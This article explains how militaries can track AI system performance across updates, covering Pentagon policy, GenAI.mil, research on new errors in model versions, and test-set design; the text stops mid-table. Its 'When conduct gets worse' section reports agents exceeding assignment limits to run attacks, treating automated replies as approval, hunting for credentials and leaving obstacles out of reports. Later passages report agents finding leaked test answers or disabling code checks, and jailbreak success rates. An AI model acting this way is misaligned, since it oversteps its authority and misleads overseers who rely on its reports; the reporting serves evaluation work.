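# Tracking the performance of military AI systems as they are updated

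## What counts as an update to a military AI system

A military AI system is software, built around a machine-learning model, that armed forces use for work such as finding vehicles in drone footage, translating messages, summarising reports or planning supply runs. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers set by running example data through the software and adjusting the weights until the outputs are close to correct. Some systems do one narrow task, such as marking tanks in satellite images. Others use large language models, the general-purpose text models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

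Military AI systems keep changing after armed forces start using them. Suppliers replace the models, military offices retrain them, and engineers adjust the software around them, sometimes every week. A change can make a system better at one job and worse at another, so earlier test results may not describe the system soldiers are using now. Tracking performance means measuring what each change does, deciding whether the changed system is fit for use, and telling the people who rely on it what is different. Most of the public evidence on how militaries do this comes from the United States, whose Department of Defense (the Pentagon) has also used the name Department of War since 2025.

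An update is any change to a fielded system that can alter its outputs. A version is one fixed, identifiable combination of model, instructions, data sources and settings. These definitions are broad so that they cover changes people rarely notice. For example, replacing one document in a folder that the system searches may change its answers as much as replacing the model.

### The parts that can change

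A change to the model is the most obvious kind of update. For example, a programme might retrain a vehicle detector on new footage so that it picks up a new type of rocket launcher. Retraining changes weights that the old detections also depended on, so the new detector may start marking farm tractors as launchers. Researchers have measured how often newer versions make errors that older versions did not.

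Language models also follow standing instructions, which the software places ahead of every question and the user usually can't see. An intelligence section might change its summarising tool's instructions from five points per report to three, to save reading time. If the warning that a source was unreliable used to come fourth, the summary would no longer include it.

Many systems search a collection of documents and add the relevant passages to the user's question before the model runs, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Staff Sgt. Star, an Army chatbot for recruiters, depends on such a collection. According to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, the chatbot draws on approved Army processes and guidance, and recruiters can ask it which waiver an applicant needs. If an editor replaces the page on waivers, the chatbot's answer will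 change even though nobody has changed the model.

Filters before and after the model block material that the supplier or the military does not allow. If a supplier tightens its filter on explosives with civilian customers in mind, a bomb-disposal team may get refusals to questions that the system answered the day before.

The same model can also give different answers on different computers. To fit a detector onto the small processor aboard a drone, engineers often store its weights with fewer digits, so that 0.4371 becomes 0.44. Each rounding error is tiny, but the software multiplies and adds millions of these numbers. As a result, a blurred shape that scored 0.51 on the old processor may score 0.49 on the new one. If the system reports everything above 0.50 as a vehicle, it will no longer report that shape.

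Changing the user interface can change which detections operators see, though people seldom think of the interface as part of the AI. For example, a map display might show every detection with a score above 0.50. If operators complain of clutter and a designer raises the default threshold to 0.70, operators will no longer see a half-hidden truck that the model still scores at 0.62.

Settings can matter as much as any of this. The Pentagon's version of Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's companies, has "auto", "fast" and "expert" reasoning modes as well as reusable "playbooks", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. If two officers ask the same question, one in fast mode and the other in expert mode, they are strictly using two versions of the system. Changing the default mode is therefore an update for everyone who doesn't select a mode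 themselves.

### Updates and drift

If the Army changes its waiver rules and an editor adds the new rules to Staff Sgt. Star's collection, that is an update. If nobody adds them, the chatbot keeps giving the old answers, which are now wrong. This is drift, a change in performance that happens because the inputs or the environment change while the version stays the same.

After a bad update, the military can return to the earlier version, which is called rollback. Rollback doesn't fix drift, because the earlier version faces the same changed world, so drift usually requires another update. A bad update and drift can also happen at the same time. For example, the military might deploy a new vehicle detector in the week of the first snow and then see detections drop. Running the old and new detectors on the same snowy images would show whether the update or the snow caused the drop, but counting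 missed vehicles in the field would not.

Some changes are hard to classify. The Pentagon launched its version of Gemini with a link to Google Search, whose contents change by the hour without anybody deciding to change the system. It makes sense to call that drift and to keep "update" for changes that somebody made. But a military unit may be unable to tell an update from drift if a supplier alters a model without notice, because the unit sees performance change although nobody there did anything.

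### The people involved

The operator is the person who uses the system's output, such as an analyst, pilot or recruiter. The commander is responsible for what the unit does with the output and decides how far to rely on it. The programme manager runs the office that buys and maintains the system, and normally has a large say in when a new version is released. Some testers measure the system alongside its builders during development (developmental testing), while others measure it with real users in realistic conditions (operational testing). The supplier makes the model or the software around it and is often the only party that knows exactly what has changed.

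In practice the roles overlap. Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks, is building a workforce of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), the commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that human staff check the agents' work daily and retrain them where necessary. Headquarters then decides which tasks an agent may do alone, though for now a human stays in the loop on all of them. Operators therefore do part of the testers' work, and the commander relies on it when deciding how far to trust the agents. This is sensible, but retraining an agent produces a new version, and the agent's good record comes from the old one.

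It can also be hard to find out who holds a role. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, is the Pentagon's main AI platform for command and control and for combining intelligence. According to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm in November 2026 who directs the programme, and the responsible office's website listed only its two most senior officials. This makes it hard for outsiders to find out who approved a given update to Maven.

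### Why updates come so often

Commercial suppliers largely determine how often updates arrive, since they release new models for all their customers and the military buys largely the same products. But the military also makes many changes itself. The Pentagon's GenAI Task Force sends small teams to build tools inside units. Its lead, Capt. Ryan Hetrick, told a conference that his team built one agent in a tent at Fort Campbell, alongside the soldiers who would use it. The Army developed Staff Sgt. Star in under three months. Teams that can build tools this quickly can also change them quickly. Opponents also adapt, with new camouflage or jamming, so the performance of a system would drift even if the system never changed.

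Cost is a less obvious cause of updates. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that the department lacks computing capacity and must choose models of the right size for each job (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Replacing a large model with a smaller, cheaper one is also an update, and the military should expect to lose some performance. Whether the loss matters depends on the job, which is a reason to measure it.

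### The January 2026 strategy memorandum

Frequent updating has also been Pentagon policy since 9 January 2026, when Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). It was one of three coordinated memoranda of that date, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. The Pentagon made the strategy public on 12 January.

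In one paragraph of his memorandum, Hegseth argues that commercial models improve so fast that the department cannot work with ones that are months or years old. He therefore directs the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office, to agree a schedule with suppliers that allows the latest models to be in use "within 30 days of public release". This is to be "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. As worded, the rule requires the department to be able to field a new model within 30 days, but does not oblige units to take every new model. Still, suppliers who compete for contracts on that criterion have good reason to push new models, and officials who report on speed have good reason to accept them. The memorandum gives the same rank to only one other criterion, "model objectivity", for which CDAO had 90 days to write benchmarks. It does not give that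 rank to how well a model does a military task, or to whether it does the task worse than its predecessor.

The passage on "blockers" is harder to interpret. Hegseth tells the department to eliminate "blockers to" a list of things that includes data sharing, contracting, test and evaluation, and authorizations to operate, the formal and mainly security-based decisions that let a system run on a military network. The more natural reading is that he counts testing among the things that slow fielding down, because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". Grammatically, the passage could also mean removing obstacles to testing. He also orders a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that are not in statute. The board can therefore waive testing required only by the department's own policy, but not testing that Congress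 has written into law.

Hegseth does ask for two kinds of measurement. CDAO must report each month on deployment velocity and operational cycle time (roughly, how quickly changes reach users) for seven "Pace-Setting Projects". It must also create metrics of usage and mission impact, which will be the main basis for deciding where money goes and which capabilities the department retires. The memorandum doesn't define mission impact. If CDAO defines it as how well people do a task with one version compared with another, it could be what performance tracking needs. Officials' public examples are mostly about time. Hetrick said that one agent cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, and that another cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. A new version could still take 90 seconds but get more of the reports wrong. Usage is an even weaker guide, because people won't immediately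 use a summarising tool less when it starts leaving out warnings.

Hegseth justifies all this by arguing that military AI is a race, which the side that learns faster will win. He writes that the department must therefore accept that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably behave as their makers and users intend. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the same case at the strategy's release, saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

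The argument for fast updates has considerable merit. If a military spends two years testing a new model before replacing the old one, its people have the worse tool for that time, and opponents do not have to wait. Hegseth wants operators to receive new capabilities and give feedback within days, with further updates in response. He also wants modular systems, in which engineers can replace individual components, and this should make it easier to reverse updates as well as install them.

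But he estimates neither risk, and which one is greater probably depends on the use. Fielding first and correcting later seems fine for a chatbot that fills in travel forms. But another of the seven projects, Agent Network, covers AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it, and feedback on those agents may come after the strike. Quick feedback also reveals a loss in performance only if somebody has recorded how the previous version did. Preparation can partly resolve the conflict between speed and testing, because a team that has its test material ready before a supplier releases a model can run the tests in well under 30 days.

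### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI, brings new models to more people than any other project. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government, for a potential audience of about three million service members, civilians and contractors. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government on 31 August 2026. A dispute over limits on military use kept Anthropic's Claude off the portal. Both new products are cleared for Impact Level 5, the highest level for sensitive but unclassified data. That clearance covers the security of the data and doesn't assess how good a model's answers are.

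The Pentagon announced in February that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil (Department of War, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*). In June, OpenAI expected it to debut in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived at the end of August, after what Tucker (2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*) described as months of security testing. Bringing in a new supplier presumably takes longer than replacing one Gemini model with the next, so this delay is not a fair test of the 30-day rule. Public sources give no figure for how often the Pentagon meets the target.

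Even the number of users is uncertain. The February announcement claimed one million. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stanley was giving 1.7 million by early July. On 22 September another official, James Mazol, repeated that total, with about 500,000 people using the portal nearly every day. A day later, MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* quotes Stanley as giving up to 2 million users a week, and the headline of Graham (2026) is *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Weekly users cannot outnumber total users, so the 1.7 million may have been out of date by September. The discrepancy is small, but usage is one of the measures that Hegseth wants to decide funding.

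The Pentagon plans to add more models and to extend them to its secret and top-secret networks. Most recently, on 13 November 2026, it changed the name of the office in charge from CDAO to the Super Intelligence Office, after the president ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Existing programmes carry on as before, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, so the duties in the January memorandum presumably pass to the renamed office.

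By July, users had also built more than 100,000 custom agents on GenAI.mil, when Gemini was the portal's only commercial assistant. Many of these agents probably have instructions and documents that a user chose for a particular job. When Google replaces the Gemini model, every agent that runs on it becomes a new version. A sergeant who built an agent to sort maintenance requests, for example, may be the only person who knows how well it worked before the change.

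## What the evidence shows about newer versions

Newer versions of a model usually do better on average, but they also get some things wrong that the older version got right. Researchers call each of these new errors a negative flip. Suppose an old version of a summarising tool handles 70 of 100 test reports correctly and a new version handles 75. The new version may handle the same 70 plus five more, or it may fail on 15 of the 70 and handle 20 others. The score is 75 either way, but in the second case staff will see 15 new errors on reports the tool used to handle correctly.

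### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

The problem first drew wide attention in the summer of 2023, when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT. In the first edition of the study, the researchers asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The share of correct answers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

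But all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), of Princeton University, raised this objection in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They gave the same versions of GPT-4 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't. They concluded that neither version could tell whether a number was prime, and that people were mistaking a change in behaviour for a loss of capability. A capability is something a model can do if the user finds the right instructions, whereas behaviour is what it does with the instructions it is given.

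Chen and colleagues then added 500 non-prime numbers to their own test. GPT-4's score still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the score of the older GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The March version of GPT-4 did better than Narayanan and Kapoor's result would suggest, probably because the new numbers were easier. Chen and colleagues picked theirs at random, so many of them were divisible by 2 or 5, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30.

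The programming results support the critics more clearly. In March, 52% of GPT-4's programs ran and passed their tests as written, but in June only 10% did. The June version added formatting marks around its code, which stopped the programs from running. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, the June version scored 70% and the March version still scored 52%. So the newer version wrote better programs, but software that ran its output directly would have broken.

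AI as Normal Technology accepts that people build routines around a model's behaviour, and that those routines can fail even if the model still has the capability. The distinction between behaviour and capability matters mainly for the remedy, because rewriting the instructions may fix a change in behaviour but can't restore a capability that the new version lacks.

Large swings were not the norm in 2023 either. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to 21 sets of language tests daily and monthly, and Chen and colleagues say most of the shifts it reported were below 5%. Answers can change more than the score does. On a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's score fell by only about four points between March and June, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

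### Losses on standard tests

Sheng and Lu (2026) made a much broader comparison in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, which appeared in August 2026. They compared five pairs of successive models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They treated a sixth pair, Llama 2 and Llama 3, separately because the newer model was so much stronger. All the models were small, with seven to nine billion weights, which their developers publish. Sheng and Lu gave both versions in each pair the same questions and made each model always choose its most likely next word, so that repeating a question would give the same answer.

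| Test | Change in accuracy across the five updates (percentage points) | Share of the old version's correct answers that the new version lost |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge, multiple choice) | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7% to 29.3% |
| GPQA (hard science, multiple choice) | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29.4% to 47.2% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6% to 23.6% |
| MATH (competition maths) | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2% to 55.2% |
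| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10.4% to 25.4% |
| MBPP (programming) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1% to 14.0% |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 combinations of update and test, but on every test, each new version got some questions wrong that the previous version had got right. One was a school maths problem about a teacher who gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students in each class paying $15 each. Qwen2.5 correctly answered $7,425. Qwen3 answered $2,925, the total from counting five weekday classes in the whole week instead of five a day.

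The highest figures in the table probably overstate how much ability the models lost. GPQA has four options per question, and the old versions got only about 28% to 33% right, so many of their correct answers must have been lucky guesses. A model that guesses again will get three-quarters of those questions wrong on average. The 55.2% figure comes from a Mistral model whose old version solved only 449 of 5,000 problems. But losses also occur when the old version is competent. Qwen2.5 solved 125 of the 164 HumanEval problems, and its successor failed 15 of those.

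Sheng and Lu mainly wanted to know whether software could flag lost answers as they happened, without anybody knowing the right answer. They tested signals that measured either one version's confidence in its answer or how much the new version differed from the old one on the same question. They scored each signal by how often it would rank a randomly chosen lost answer as riskier than a randomly chosen kept one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect signal would score 1.

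No signal worked in every case. The new version's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions, scoring between 0.82 and 0.85 on MMLU-Pro, but only when somebody had already picked out the questions the old version got right. On all the questions together, which is closer to real use, it scored 0.59 to 0.63. On one programming test with the Gemma update, it scored 0.42, which is worse than chance. Signals that compared the two versions helped more often on hard maths and programming, though not for every update, and combining several of them rarely beat the best one.

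On MMLU-Pro, the old version's low confidence in a correct answer predicted fairly well that the new version would get the question wrong, but on HumanEval it was close to useless for most updates. Testers who recheck only the cases that were difficult for the old version would therefore miss many of the new errors.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. In three trials, overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one, stayed the same in another and fell by 0.3 points in the third. The improvement came from a test with only 17 lost answers, and they chose the signals after seeing the results. Most of these signals also require access to a model's internal numbers, which suppliers of closed models such as Gemini and ChatGPT don't normally give to customers. For now, a military can't rely on being warned when an update has spoiled an answer, so it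 has to test the new version beforehand.

### Losses on a judging task

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (October 2026), Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab studied a task closer to office work. A model reads a search query and a passage, then grades the passage's relevance from 0 to 3. An intelligence section might use a model in much the same way to decide which reports an analyst should read first. Yu and colleagues compared the models' grades with human grades on two public collections, and counted a grade as correct only if it matched exactly.

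The researchers tested 23 versions from six model families: Gemini Flash, Gemini Flash Lite, GPT Mini, GPT Nano, Qwen and Llama. They used two sets of instructions, UMBRELA and EXAM, and kept both fixed while the models changed. Under UMBRELA, the model grades a passage directly. Under EXAM, it rates how well the passage answers a list of questions, and those ratings are then converted into a grade.

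| Update | Instructions | Accuracy, old to new | Correct grades lost, as a share of all grades | As a share of the old version's correct grades (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | UMBRELA | 58.0% to 37.2% | 28.0% | 48% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | EXAM | 44.7% to 48.3% | 11.5% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | UMBRELA | 58.8% to 45.8% | 22.6% | 38% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | UMBRELA | 23.4% to 38.3% | 6.7% | 29% |
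| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | UMBRELA | 43.5% to 50.5% | 4.8% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | EXAM | 48.8% to 53.2% | 11.5% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | UMBRELA | 48.3% to 48.9% | 2.3% | 5% |

The accuracy figures are averages of the two collections, and the last column divides the losses by the old version's average. Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades, but it fits their accuracy results only as a share of all grades. Accuracy fell by about 21 points from 58%, which is already a loss of more than a third of the correct grades. As a share of all grades, 28.0% means that GPT-5 Mini got wrong about half of what GPT-4o Mini got right.

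Yu and colleagues conclude that major updates can be very disruptive while minor ones can be fairly stable. Google released Gemini Flash 3.5 to 3.8 within about three and a half months, and each update lost fewer of the previous version's correct grades than the one before. If an intelligence section were sorting 1,000 reports, losses like those between 3.7 and 3.8 would mean 23 reports that the old version graded correctly and the new one doesn't. With losses like those between the two GPT Mini models, there would be 280. But the version number alone is a poor guide to how disruptive an update will be. Llama 3.1 sounds like a small revision of Llama 3, but it lost more than a quarter of the older model's correct grades. The worst result in Sheng and Lu's study came from updating a model from version 0.2 to 0.3.

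The instructions mattered as much as the model. GPT-5 Mini looks much worse than GPT-4o Mini with the UMBRELA instructions and slightly better with EXAM. But for the Gemini update from 2.5 to 3.5, EXAM produced more than twice as many losses. So a team can't assume that instructions that suit its current model will suit the next one, or that more detailed instructions will protect it from losses.

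Random variation doesn't seem to explain the results, since overall accuracy barely changed when Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini Flash models three times on one collection. They also asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to explain why newer Gemini Flash versions had lost correct grades. With UMBRELA, the most common reason, at 31.3%, was that the newer version gave too much weight to one detail. With EXAM, in 18.3% of the losses, the model reasoned correctly but gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning. I would treat these percentages with caution, since a model from the same family did the sorting and people checked only 50 cases.

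Together, the two 2026 studies settle part of the argument from 2023. Across model families, newer versions often get wrong some items that earlier versions got right, even when the average score rises. A test with one right answer and formatting marks around code don't fully explain these losses, since Sheng and Lu extracted the programs before running them. But the studies don't show how much capability the newer models lost. The GPT Mini results lend some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, since the same model did much worse or slightly better depending on the instructions.

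### When conduct gets worse

AI agents can also become more capable while getting worse at staying within their instructions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has compared several OpenAI models in this respect. GPT-6 Astra is clearly better at cyber tasks than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In one AISI test, Astra took control of a well-defended simulated network in every run it completed, while Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

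In September 2026, AISI published a comparison of how the models behaved when given a limited assignment. Astra completed an attack on simulated software outside the limits of its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still carried out some attacks after AISI clarified the limits in its instructions. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

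We can't infer from these rates how often Astra would do this in real use, because AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity, and Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Completing an attack also takes skill, so part of the gap may exist because Sol tried and failed, rather than because it was more careful. Even so, an agent that has become able to complete attacks it shouldn't have started is a greater danger to anyone defending a network.

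OpenAI, by contrast, describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In the company's simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misconduct and Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. But Astra received more flags for searching for passwords and similar credentials. The two sets of results are compatible, because ordinary programming work may give an agent few reasons to exceed its limits. A separate AISI exercise found no steady trend among earlier versions. GPT-5.4 broke the rules of cyber tests in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, according to The Decoder.

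At the end of September 2026, OpenAI gave a clearer example when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to give up on hard ones, but worse at staying within the limits that users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It was also less reliable at telling users what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). These faults may be connected to the improvement, since an agent that persists through obstacles will sometimes break a rule that is in its way.

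OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the safety report, in which the company rated the new model's conduct as similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most tests. But the newer model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This would matter to a commander who supervises agents through their reports. Army Cyber Command's staff, for instance, could see fewer problems after an update because the agents were leaving more of them out.

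### The case for updating anyway

These losses are not a good reason to keep old versions by default, because the gains are often much larger. On school maths, Google's Gemma 2 lost 32 of Gemma 1.1's correct answers and gained around 500. Going back to an old version can also lose more correct answers than updating did. On Yu and colleagues' items, updating from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost correct answers on 6.7%, while going back would lose them on 21.8%.

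Older versions can also be easier to manipulate. Chen and colleagues used a well-known trick to get GPT-4 to answer questions it was supposed to refuse. The trick worked on 78% of the questions in March 2023 and on 31% in June. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more resistant than Sol to prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a document or web page the model reads. A military has more reason than most users to want that protection. It may eventually have to update anyway, because suppliers withdraw old models. In 2023, OpenAI kept its earlier versions available for only a few months.

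The evidence that newer models are better is also stronger for some tasks than for others. Newer models nearly always did better than older ones on Sheng and Lu's tests, but Yu and colleagues found no consistent improvement on relevance grading. I think the most likely explanation is that developers pay close attention to well-known maths, programming and knowledge tests, and much less to how their models respond to other people's grading instructions. Most military uses probably resemble the grading task more than the well-known tests.

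### How far the results apply to military tasks

Neither 2026 study used a military task. Sheng and Lu tested small models on exam questions. Yu and colleagues used two collections of web searches, and say that other tasks and languages need testing. The percentages from these studies are therefore not a reliable guide to how many errors an update to Maven or GenAI.mil will cause. A large model that already does a task almost perfectly would probably lose fewer correct answers than these small ones did, but a model that works with poor radio transcripts in a less common language might lose more.

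The general pattern should carry over, because it appeared in every model family the researchers tested and on quite different tasks. It also isn't limited to language models. Sheng and Lu trace the idea of a negative flip to earlier research on computer vision, the technology behind vehicle detectors. But their results can't show how often a retrained detector will miss a tank it used to find.

Civilian results are least useful for judging how serious a new error is. The studies weight every answer equally, so an update that corrects 20 answers but gets 15 others newly wrong counts as an improvement. Suppose a new translation model gets 20 more routine phrases right but now translates a local word for "minefield" as "field". A patrol leader would be right to refuse it, even though its average score has gone up.

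## Setting up a baseline and a protected test set

Before a new version arrives, testers need a baseline, which is a recorded measurement of the version now in use. Without it, if a new translation model mistranslates "minefield", they can't tell whether the old model did too. They also need test material that the supplier hasn't seen, because a supplier can raise a score on familiar questions without improving the system.

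### What testers record first

Testers start with a list of the jobs people use the system for. Each job has to be specific enough to score, such as "summarises a patrol report in five points and keeps any warning about the source" rather than "supports intelligence analysis". Operators are the best people to ask, since they often use a general tool for jobs its buyers never planned.

For each job, testers then decide which errors do the most harm, because this determines what they should measure. Accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct, is often a poor choice. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack. The model would be right 99.99999% of the time but useless, because it would miss every attack. Two common alternatives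 are recall, the share of real targets that a model finds, and precision, the share of its reports that are correct. The F1 score combines the two with equal weight.

Suppose testers give two detectors the same 1,000 images, 60 of which show a rocket launcher.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers found | 54 | 36 |
| Launchers missed | 6 | 24 |
| False alarms | 36 | 4 |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
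| Precision | 60% | 90% |
| F1 score | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 97.2% |

Detectors A and B have the same F1 score, and B has higher accuracy. But a helicopter crew planning a route should prefer A, because B misses four times as many launchers. A unit choosing what to strike might prefer B, since 36 of A's 90 reports are wrong. If A were the old version and B the new one, anyone who looked only at accuracy would call the update an improvement. So testers need to talk to the people who will use the system before they pick a measure.

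An average can also hide a loss in one operating condition. Suppose a test set has 900 daytime images and 100 night images. The old detector gets 90% of the daytime images and 80% of the night images right, or 89% overall. The new one gets 93% and 65%, or 90.2% overall. The overall score has gone up, but the detector is much worse at night. Testers therefore divide the test set into slices, such as night imagery, snow, translated reports or a particular dialect. They should choose the main slices in advance, because anyone who searches through enough slices afterwards will find some whose scores fell by chance. Each slice also needs enough items, because with only 20 night images, one error moves the score by five points.

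Testers then set a pass mark for each job and each important slice. For example, a detector might have to find 90% of launchers by day and 85% at night, with no more than 40 false alarms per 1,000 images. Testers can base these figures on the performance of trained people working unaided, the performance of the current version, and the harm an error would cause. They should set the pass marks before they see the new version's results, when nobody yet has a reason to lower them.

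Every component that can change needs a version identifier, including the model, instructions, documents, filters, settings and hardware. For files that the military holds, the identifier can be a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anybody alters even one character. Testers can't calculate a hash for a commercial model that runs on the supplier's computers, so they have to rely on the supplier's version name, and on the supplier not changing the model behind that name. The test set and the scoring program need identifiers too, because fixing a fault in the scoring program may change the score even if the system hasn't changed.

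Finally, testers run the current version on the whole test set and keep every output. They can then see which items a new version gets wrong that the current one got right, which they couldn't tell from an overall score such as 89%. They can also rescore the outputs if they later realise they should have been counting missing warnings. Language models may answer the same question differently each time, so it makes sense to run each item several times and keep all the answers. Nobody can run a model once its supplier has withdrawn it, so when a supplier announces a withdrawal date, testers should run the old model on every item they have, including new ones they haven't used yet.

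### The four kinds of dataset

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), a manual for operational testing, divides an AI system's data into four sets. The manual excludes generative AI, including the chatbots on GenAI.mil, until test procedures for it mature, but the reasons for the division also apply to chatbots.

| Dataset | Purpose | Source | Do developers have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
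| Training | Teaching the model | Real data, synthetic data or both | Yes |
| Validation | Checking how well the model is learning and adjusting the training settings | The same population as the training data | Yes |
| Test | Measuring what the finished model can and can't do | Possibly the same population again | Yes, and testers have it too |
| Independent test | Judging operational performance | Realistic scenarios, with new conditions and some faulty inputs | No |

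The independent test set must not share any items with the other three. Even honest developers can spoil a test that they can see. If they notice that their detector misses launchers parked beside barns, they will add pictures of barns to the training data. This is good engineering, and it will raise the score. But launchers under trees may be as hard to find as before, and the test no longer measures how well the detector handles situations its developers didn't prepare for.

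Under the manual, the programme manager and the testers appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test data, and the testers do not share the independent set. The set has to grow, because nobody can foresee every condition before a system is in use. For example, a detector's first independent set might contain no data from snowy conditions, and testers would add some after the first winter. Under the manual, planners are to define in advance how the set will grow.

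Withholding data isn't enough if it all comes from the same place. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, developers commonly set aside 10% to 30% of their collected data and may give part of that portion to outside testers. If the developers took all their pictures in a desert in summer, the outside testers will get desert pictures too. The guidebook warns that a poor system may then appear effective, so the manual's requirement for new conditions matters as much as secrecy.

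### How a test set loses its value

A test set becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if its items stay secret. Suppose a supplier submits 20 versions of a model to a 400-item test. Each version would be right 80% of the time in the field, but they fail on different items. The best of the 20 will probably score about 84% by luck. If the supplier delivers that version, the military will overestimate its accuracy in the field by about four percentage points.

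Testers can slow this down by limiting the number of submissions and telling the supplier only whether a version passed, but then the supplier doesn't know what to fix. A reasonable compromise is to describe the type of failure, such as missed launchers at dusk, and share a few examples. Testers then permanently remove those examples from the independent set.

Test items can also leak into training data. Somebody may post them on a public website, or send them to a commercial model under terms that let the supplier train on what users type. AI agents sometimes find answers during the test. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing advanced AI, discovered that agents had found the answer to a hacking exercise in a configuration file, where somebody had left it by accident. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists other cases in which models looked up solutions online or disabled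 checks in the code they were supposed to fix. Leaks are especially troublesome when testers compare versions, because a more capable agent may find an answer that its predecessor missed and score higher without being any better at the job.

In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched a civilian testbed to reduce the risk of leaks. It tests volunteers' models in a closed environment, on data that the developers haven't seen. The first tasks all involve analysing images, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*. A military could similarly test each new version on computers it controls, so that the test questions never pass through the supplier's public service.

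Even a secret test set goes out of date when the battlefield changes. If opponents start welding metal cages over their tanks, a detector can keep scoring 90% on last year's images while missing most of the tanks at the front. Radio slang and report formats change as well. Testers can check for such changes by regularly comparing recent inputs from the field with the test set.

### A fixed core and a refreshed part

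To deal with ageing, testers can split the independent test set in two. They leave one part, the core, unchanged so that they can compare scores over several years. They refresh the other part with recent material, and run both the old and the new version on every new item. Suppose they get these results:

| | Fixed core (600 items) | New items (200 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 88% | 76% |
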